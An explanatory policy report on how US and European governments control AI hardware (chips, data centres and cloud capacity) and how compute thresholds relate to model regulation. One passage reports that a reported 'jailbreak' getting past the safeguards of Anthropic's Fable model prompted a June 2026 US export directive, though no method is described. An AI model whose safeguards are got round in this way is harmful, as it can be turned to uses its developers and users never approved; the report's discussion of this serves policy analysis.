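# Government Control over AI Computing Hardware: Chips, Data Centres and Cloud Capacity in US and European Policy

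## What hardware does a large AI model need, and who controls it?

Large AI models run on specialised processors. A few companies, most of them American, design these chips, and one company in Taiwan makes nearly all of them. Thousands of chips work together in data centres that can use as much electricity as a town, and many users rent this capacity over a network. "Compute" is the usual term for the computing power that trains and runs AI models, along with the chips and facilities that supply it.

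In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and US and European governments have since come to treat computing power as a strategic asset. The US government decides which foreign buyers may have the best chips, subsidises factories and holds shares in a chipmaker. The European Union helps pay for supercomputers and chip plants, and in June 2026 the European Commission proposed two further laws, on chips and on cloud services, which have not yet passed. Each of these measures applies to a particular link in a long supply chain, and how well it can work depends a good deal on how many suppliers there are at that link.

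### What the chips do, and how to measure it

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. In training, the developer feeds the model text, compares its predictions with the actual text, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the chips use them to compute an answer to a user's question. Both training and inference require an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Most of these calculations do not depend on one another, so an AI chip, which is a processor built to do thousands of them at once, finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor.

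Training or running a large AI model takes more than one chip. The H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022 and which has become the field's unit of comparison, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so storing it takes at least thirteen H100s. Training needs many more, partly because the chips must also store intermediate results and partly because training on so few would take decades. The chips divide the work and exchange results at every step, which makes the connections between them nearly as important as the chips. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from a policy think tank, cites an estimate that larger numbers of chips account for about 40 per cent of the growth in training compute, longer training runs for some 33 per cent and better chips for 27 per cent.

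Producing a single answer (inference) takes less computing power than training a model, but a popular model answers many people at once, so inference can still require a lot of computing power in total. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing on a Commission proposal, notes that small language models can run on an ordinary computer, while large ones need powerful servers.

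Computing work is measured in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run has a total in FLOP, and a chip has a speed in FLOP per second. An H100 chip can do at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At that speed, one chip would need around 3,200 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Thirty thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of top speed would finish in a little over three months.

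US export rules measure a chip's power with a single number, total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The rules multiply by length because chips work roughly twice as fast on numbers half as long. Without this correction, the same chip would look about twice as powerful at 8 bits as at 16.

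The H100 makes a good worked example, with one trap in it. The datasheet from Nvidia gives 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the faster version of the chip, and marks the figure with an asterisk. That speed assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a guide from a company that rents out chips, separates the two speeds and puts the ordinary or "dense" one at 989 trillion. TPP uses the dense speed:

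989 × 16 = 15,824, or roughly 15,800.

At 8 bits the dense speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 gives almost exactly the same TPP. Nvidia also sells the H100 as a slower plug-in card, which has a TPP of about 12,100 by the same method, so versions of a chip with the same name can have different TPPs.

TPP measures arithmetic but not memory. This omission matters for inference because a chip producing an answer spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. *AI chips*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, includes a new index that adds memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw arithmetic.

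### From a design to a finished chip

Nvidia leads in chip design, the first step in the chain. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that Nvidia accounted for about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by the end of 2025, and for over 66 per cent of the computing capacity in use. A slide in *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, gives Nvidia over 80 per cent of the accelerator market. The two figures probably measure different things, since Google, the second-largest designer, builds its chips mainly for its own data centres and an estimate of market sales may leave them out. Amazon and AMD, both American, and China's Huawei follow Google. Huawei accounted for about 6 per cent of the chips in 2025, but its chips are comparatively weak, and Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much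 computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Factories make chips by using light to print patterns onto a silicon disc, layer by layer. Lithography machines do this printing, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes EUV machines, and it needs a Dutch licence to export them. American and Japanese firms, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, supply much of the other chipmaking equipment. The industry association SEMI (2026) forecasts total chipmaking equipment sales of $165.9 billion this year.

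Few chip designers own a factory. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, and for advanced AI chips that means Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Its share of all foundry sales reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its share of AI chips is higher, close to the whole market, because the overall figure includes simpler chips that many foundries can make. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all rely on TSMC, while Huawei, which lost access because of US export controls, uses a separate supply chain. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) adds that TSMC's most advanced lines are running at full capacity. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, though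 it is investing in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. HBM is the most expensive component in the finished product, and in late 2025 it was perhaps the tightest limit on output. Three companies make nearly all of it. The two South Korean ones together had about 83 per cent of sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. The ranking of the three can change quickly. Samsung's share rose from 15 to 33 per cent in the year to that quarter.

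In the last step, packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and its memory so close together that they behave almost as one chip. Packaging used to be routine, but capacity is now scarce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks it alongside memory and advanced processor manufacturing as one of the inputs under strain.

| Link | Leading suppliers and home country | Latest share | Source |
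|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (US) | Over 66% of AI computing capacity in use, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Epoch AI |
| Fabrication, all foundry chips | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) | 72.5%, 5.9% and 5.4% of sales, second quarter of 2026 | The Tribune |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 50%, 33% and 18% of sales, second quarter of 2026 (rounded) | Counterpoint Research |
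| Ownership of AI chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (US) | 71% of AI computing capacity, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* |

EUV lithography has a single supplier, and the manufacture and packaging of advanced AI chips are nearly as concentrated. A shortage at any of these steps delays every later one, and a new chip factory takes years to build. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) concluded in May that chip production was now limiting how fast anyone can add AI capacity.

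### From the chip to rented capacity

Server makers put several AI chips in a box with ordinary processors, networking gear and cooling. There is much more competition here. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of the assembly, and American brands such as Dell and Supermicro sell finished machines. A good deal of the work happens in Mexico, which supplied roughly a quarter of US imports of AI-related goods in 2025, according to a study summarised in Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion*. That category includes cooling systems and electrical equipment as well as computers.

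The servers go into data centres, where ownership is also concentrated. Five American companies hold 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the best known of the "hyperscalers", the very large cloud companies, and Epoch AI also counts Meta and Oracle among them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that America's biggest technology firms will spend some $670 billion on compute this year, or about 2 per cent of US GDP. The capacity of the largest single site has grown even faster than the total, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's big data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

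All of this needs electricity. A current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and cooling and other overheads roughly double that, so a site with 100,000 chips needs about 200 megawatts. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a combined power capacity in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Chips get about 40 per cent more efficient each year, but total consumption keeps rising because companies install them faster than that. No company leads the world market for this power, because local utilities supply it over local grids. A site therefore depends on whether its grid has room, and Carnegie lists grid capacity, permits and political opposition as tightening limits in the United States. This is compatible with the CNAS view that chips are the bottleneck, since a company may be short of chips in one place and of a grid connection in another.

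The last link is rental. Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out. They are customers of cloud companies, which sell access to their machines over a network. The EU's cybersecurity agency divides cloud services into three kinds, which the European Parliament's briefing sets out:

- With infrastructure services, the customer rents raw processing, storage or networking, for example a virtual computer on which to install an operating system.
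- Platform services add the tools for building and running one's own applications.
- Application services are finished programs, such as office software or videoconferencing.

AI developers mostly need raw computing capacity. This can be very easy to get. Spheron, for example, rents out H100 chips by the minute without a contract. The main sellers of large-scale capacity are the American hyperscalers, and Europe also depends heavily on them.

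### How big the market is, and where the chips have gone

AI has enlarged the chip industry within two years. Sales of all semiconductors came to $795.6 billion in 2025. In June, WSTS, the industry's statistics body, forecast sales of $1.51 trillion for 2026 (*Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026*, 2026). On 1 December it raised that forecast to $1.80 trillion (full table in Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027*, 2026).

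Much of that increase comes from higher prices. Memory accounts for almost four-fifths of the increase, and WSTS attributes the jump in memory sales partly to demand from AI data centres and partly to higher average prices. Without memory, the market still grows by about 38 per cent in 2026, compared with 127 per cent overall. The research firm Gartner (2026) expects AI data centres to account for 36.5 per cent of all chip revenue in 2026 and more than 53 per cent by 2030.

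The newest estimate of where computing power is located comes from an Epoch AI dataset of October 2026, which combines customs records with domestic production figures. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes for itself. China received 18 per cent of the chips by number, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The gap between the US and Chinese shares of compute has been widening. The US share was 60 to 63 per cent between 2022 and 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the yearly numbers reproduced in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*.

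The evidence for the European Union is more limited. MUFG's slide, citing Epoch AI and the US Federal Reserve, puts the EU's share below 5 per cent. The figure is rough and older, but nothing in the newer data suggests that Europe has caught up.

These percentages are uncertain. Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, and the notes to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* say that most of its estimates could be off by about half in either direction. Epoch adds up different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents" based on their top speeds at 8-bit precision, but real performance can differ from the specification. Smuggled chips are also hard to find in customs records. And a chip's location does not show who is using it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes this limit in its own count of large clusters, many of which are open to customers elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six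 Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of the compute available to Chinese companies is in other countries, where they rent it.

### Where a government can act

The chain offers seven places to intervene:

- design, by funding domestic chip designers or denying foreign ones the software they work with;
- machines, by licensing exports of lithography and other equipment;
- manufacture, by paying for factories at home or restricting whom a foundry may serve;
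- sale, by requiring an export licence for finished chips;
- siting, by granting or refusing land and permits for data centres;
- power, by deciding who gets a grid connection and how soon;
- rental, by limiting remote access or choosing which cloud services public bodies may buy.

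## Why did American and European policymakers turn to hardware?

The United States introduced chip controls in October 2022, a year before the 2023 presidential order on AI models. The EU had a chips law and a supercomputing programme by 2023, but its main response to AI was the AI Act, which regulates how companies build and use the software. Computing power became central to European AI policy later, largely because of worries about slow growth and dependence on American cloud companies.

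It is fair to say that the US federal government dropped its rules for AI models and turned to chips and data centres instead between January 2025 and June 2026. That description does not fit US policy after June 2026, and it never fitted Europe well.

### From the 2023 order to the AI Action Plan

President Joe Biden's order of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), used hardware mainly as a source of information. Developers of powerful models had to give the Commerce Department their safety test results and report the computing systems that could train such models. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ* (2024), a Greek trade-press report, the department also proposed that American cloud companies tell the government when foreign developers used their servers to train powerful models that could be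 used maliciously. The reasoning was that if officials knew where the largest computing systems were, they would know roughly who could build a dangerous model.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which commissioned an action plan. National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* reports that the new order also directed his advisers to look for anything done under Biden's order that might obstruct the new policy.

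The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. In the foreword, Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". One of the plan's three pillars is infrastructure, which a summary in the National Law Review breaks down into data centres, chip factories, the power grid and faster permits. Trump's officials wanted America to have more large computing clusters, whereas Biden's had wanted to know who owned them.

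Trump signed at least three executive orders on the day of the launch, according to the White House's *AI Action Plan* page. One was about exporting American AI technology, and another was about speeding up permits for data centres. The third was meant to keep "woke AI" out of the federal government, which shows that the administration was still interested in regulating models even at the height of the turn to hardware.

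### From the AI Act to the June 2026 package

The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Its heaviest obligations fall on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots.

A month after the EU's AI Act entered into force, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on why the EU was falling behind economically. According to a European Parliament briefing, Draghi argued that Europe needs computing and AI for its digital transformation, which would raise growth and living standards. The report recommended more computing capacity, more European control over cloud services, and a law to achieve both.

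EU leaders also cited the Draghi report when they called for lighter regulation, and in November 2024 they promised a "simplification revolution", according to the Council of the EU's June 2026 press release *Artificial Intelligence*. The hardware programme and the loosening of the AI Act therefore both stem from the report. The Commission's 2025 AI Continent Action Plan included both computing infrastructure and regulatory simplification among its five priorities. This is the best European evidence for the idea that hardware has replaced software rules.

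What happened to the Act itself was more modest. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, insisted that "This is not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, and said companies needed technical standards and guidelines first. Parliament agreed on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* records. The amendment took effect on 27 July. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) sets out the resulting timetable:

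| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Effect of the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including systemic-risk rules for the largest | Already applies | No delay |
| Most transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | No delay |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Delayed from 2 August 2026 |
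| High-risk systems built into products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Delayed |

Critics dislike the amendment for opposite reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates, that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only given itself more time. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reports the worry that the changes go too far. The Act is not retroactive, so a hiring system that reaches the market before December 2027 could stay outside the rules indefinitely unless its maker changes it substantially. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply by the end of 2030. The second objection seems more serious, because the delay could become a lasting exemption for some products. Neither objection concerns the rules for general-purpose models, which need the most computing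 power. If anything, the EU has strengthened enforcement for those models. Its AI Office can now open investigations, carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover.

The Commission published its hardware package on 3 June 2026, thirteen days before Parliament voted for the delay. The package contained the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) and a revision of the Chips Act. In its explanatory memorandum to CADA, the Commission describes computing infrastructures as "strategic resources critical to the Union's economic security, sovereignty, resilience, and competitiveness" and no longer "mere technical assets". It says another law is needed because the AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights but "does not cover aspects of sovereignty".

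### Four motives, and who holds them

Rivalry with China is mostly an American motive, shared by Republicans and Democrats. In the first week of December 2026, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at hearings about the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Huang denied knowing of it. China matters much less to the European Commission's case for CADA. The foreign companies at issue there are three hyperscalers with over 70 per cent of the European cloud market.

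Europe's most distinctive motive is independence from foreign suppliers. European cloud providers' market share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission fears that foreign laws could give other governments access to European data, and that decisions made abroad could interrupt services. The United States has a similar worry about its reliance on Taiwanese chip factories.

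Industrial policy has supporters on both sides of the Atlantic. Draghi wanted growth, and the White House expects both economic and security benefits from having the world's largest "AI ecosystem".

Safety oversight was White House policy under Biden. By September 2026, some of its most prominent American advocates were the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with it. Trump dismissed the calls and described the claim that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Members of Congress from both parties have proposed safety bills anyway. Europe still regulates AI safety mainly through the AI Act.

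These motives often lead to different policies. Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* notes that the plan includes both tighter export controls to counter China and a policy of "Exporting American AI". The argument for selling chips abroad is that whoever has the largest ecosystem will set the world's standards, while the argument against is that chips in a rival's data centres strengthen the rival. An administration can try to do both by selling to friendly countries and refusing adversaries, but this only works if the chips stay in those friendly countries. It also leaves unclear how to treat a country that buys from both sides.

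American exports also conflict with European policy, because a European ministry's move to an American cloud is a success for the US government but adds to the dependence that the EU wants to reduce. Several non-European organisations have already called CADA discriminatory, and the United States has been pressing the EU to weaken its digital rules more generally.

Europe's own plans also conflict. The Commission aims to triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years, and building that fast will probably mean buying more chips from foreign suppliers. Europe might gain more control over its cloud services without gaining any over the chips they run on.

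### Has hardware replaced software rules?

The Trump administration returned to the oversight of models with an executive order dated 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It had pulled an earlier version at the last minute, when technology executives were already at the White House for the signing (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026).

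Under the order, agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out or defend against cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the government helps to choose those partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a post in which the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and said that such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

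The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump had revoked. It describes a change of emphasis from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also points to a weakness in a voluntary system, since a major developer can decline to take part. The order covers models based on what they can do, regardless of how much computing power went into them.

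Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive covering its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

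The letter gave no details of the security concern. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration, which revealed a few minor, already-known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of this, and the government has not published its own evidence. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

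On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restrictions in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. The letter also covered "deemed exports". Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as sending it abroad, so a trade rule could apply inside Anthropic's own offices. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also licenses chip exports, issued the directive, applying to software an instrument Washington uses for hardware.

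Nine days before this episode, the Commission had warned that a foreign decision could interrupt services Europeans depend on. But a European-owned data centre would not have kept Fable running for European customers, because the restriction was on the model. More computing capacity protects Europe from this kind of cut-off only if it can run a good model that Washington cannot withdraw.

On 26 June OpenAI then confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of organisations vetted by the government, but said this should not become the long-term default. Such limits raise the conflict between security and rivalry again, this time over software. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, warns that they could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors sell their own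 models.

Think tanks that seldom agree have described the result in similar terms. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto system of involuntary preapproval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same case and notes that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. A legal analysis in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully impose licensing without statutory authority, and that the June order invokes none. The Anthropic directive partly avoided that problem by relying on export law. Such directives formally concern foreigners, but this one also cut off Americans' access to the models.

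In the autumn the administration went back to voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that on 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord that the president called "self-policing". On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

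Congress may replace this improvised system with one established by law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were under consideration on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Backers | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
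| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Approval needed before each release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for unintended actions, possible limits on the pace of development |

None of these bills is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced some of them. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that California, New York and Illinois already have laws on the safety of the most advanced models. American software rules therefore persisted even while the White House opposed them.

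Hardware controls have therefore not replaced software rules in general. At the US federal level, however, controls on chips do have a firmer legal basis than controls on models. Chip exporters work under published licensing rules, whereas the government has dealt with model developers through voluntary agreements, an unpublished framework and, in Anthropic's case, a letter.

The bills would narrow that difference and may also tie the two kinds of rule more closely together. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered any developer that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, so computing power determined who had to follow the software rules. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit "inputs to the development of frontier models", which could well include chips. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers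 to halt a model, but most of the Act's other measures would not start for 18 months.

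## Is compute easier to control than software?

A government that wants to influence powerful AI can try to regulate the data, the algorithms, the finished model or the computers. The most thorough case for regulating the computers is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), by nineteen researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and other institutions. They argue that large amounts of compute are easy to detect, withhold and measure, and that only a few companies can supply them. When they wrote, the computing power used for notable AI systems was doubling about every six months. Developers have since learned to do much more with less compute, which greatly weakens some parts of the argument but hardly affects others.

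### How chips differ from data, algorithms and models

The paper grades the ingredients of AI, and the trained model that results, on four properties. The grades are judgements, not measurements.

| Ingredient or result | Easy to detect | Easy to withhold | Easy to measure | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
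| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Large AI computing clusters are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and it needs a large building, a grid connection and permits. Software is much smaller. An algorithm may be a few pages of code on a laptop, and even a very large model's weights fit on a few disks. However, a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what its chips are doing, and most data centres also run non-AI work. To find out who trained which model, a government needs the owner's records, and collecting them raises privacy problems.

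AI chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep other people from using them. Anyone who wants to run a calculation on a chip must own or rent it, and the owner can always disconnect a customer. A chip can also do only so much work at once, so computing time taken by one user is unavailable to everyone else. A published algorithm has neither feature, since anyone can copy it for almost nothing and nobody can take it back. The US government, for example, tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

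Model weights are an intermediate case. A company can keep them on its own servers, but once it publishes them or someone steals them, they spread like any other file. The Commerce Department was able to get two Anthropic models switched off by directive in June 2026 because Anthropic had never released their weights. The same directive would have had very little effect on a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

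Compute is easy to quantify because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Data is harder to quantify because a word count is a poor measure of how useful the text is. Researchers' talent is harder still, because citation counts favour older scientists and vary between fields. Governments that track individual researchers also soon raise civil liberties concerns.

The AI chip supply chain is concentrated at ASML, TSMC and a few chip designers, so a government can regulate most of the world's AI chips through a handful of companies, whereas data and algorithms don't depend on any comparable supplier. New suppliers cannot easily replace these companies, because EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

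Sastry and colleagues think that regulating the use of finished models, as governments do with most products, would be inadequate for the most severe risks. Running one copy of a model may take only a few dozen chips, so a regulator is unlikely to find every copy, and criminals or hostile states could run stolen ones. Training a leading model, by contrast, takes thousands of chips, usually in one place, and happens before there is a model to steal.

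### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

The paper describes three uses for these properties. The first is visibility, which means knowing who can build advanced AI. A government could require cloud companies and developers to report large training runs, or it could join an international registry of chips. Biden's 2023 order served this purpose by requiring reports on models and computing clusters.

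Allocation means changing who has compute and what they do with it. Examples include publicly funded supercomputers for universities and start-ups, and a decision to sell chips to one country but not another. A government could also use allocation to slow AI development as a whole.

Ideas for enforcement are the least developed. Training depends on fast links between chips, so a manufacturer could build chips that connect only in small groups. These would be usable for modest work but nearly useless for a giant training run. A chip might also stop working when its permission expires, or require digital keys from several parties before a large run can begin.

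The nineteen researchers disagree about which, if any, of these measures are desirable. They warn that careless versions could invade privacy, leak trade secrets and concentrate power in whoever controls the chips. The main safeguard they propose is to exempt small-scale computing.

### What a training-compute threshold does

Several laws use the total number of operations in a training run to decide which models or developers to scrutinize. This measure is attractive because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists.

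| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" | In force |
| Biden's 2023 order | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer reported its training, security measures and safety tests to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | The developer has mandatory safety duties | Enacted |

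Under the AI Act, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Because the threshold can misclassify models in either direction, a developer may argue that a model above it is harmless, and the Commission may designate a model below it that raises concerns.

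Biden's order covered computing clusters as well as training runs, with a separate threshold for clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. At 16-bit precision, that is about 100,000 H100s, which could finish a 10^26-operation training run in under twelve days at top speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40 per cent of top speed. Hardware thresholds have since returned in a different form in the US remote-access rule of November 2026, which sets one at 12 million TPP.

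### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that suggest the American threshold of 10^26 operations is badly placed. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world, took less than that to train, and many took far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without a training run above 10^26 operations.

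The reach of a compute threshold depends on whether the law applies to developers or to individual models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act applied to developers, so a single training run above the threshold would have brought the whole company under the law. A law that applied to each model separately would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25 floating-point operations, the European figure.

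Kaplan's disclosure also weakens the claim that compute is easy to measure. Outsiders can count a company's chips, at least roughly, but they cannot see how many operations went into one model. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, that training Mythos took around 10^27 operations. Kaplan said "most", so Mythos could be an exception and the guess could still be right. But Anthropic says that people often overestimate its training compute, and a regulator that relied on such estimates would have been prone to the same error.

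Algorithmic progress is even harder to observe. The evaluation group METR had privileged access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers move faster.

Public data give a rough speed for this progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. They then related the score to training compute with a simple formula:

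C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the capability score, F is the training compute, k measures how much capability a developer gains from extra compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta, because models in one family share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives 5.9, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

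Suppose that some capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. The table applies the sixfold rate and an older estimate of threefold a year, given in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The last column shows how many H100s, running at 40 per cent of top speed, could complete the computation in a little over three months if the sixfold rate holds.

| Time from now | FLOP needed, falling 3× a year | FLOP needed, falling 6× a year | H100s needed at the 6× rate |
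|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 10^26 | 30,000 |
| One year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,000 |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 830 |
| Three years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 140 |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for the capability drops below the EU's threshold after about fifteen months. After three years, the chips needed draw roughly 175 kilowatts before cooling, compared with 38 megawatts at the start. That is about the demand of an office building, which satellite images would not reveal and a grid operator would not notice.

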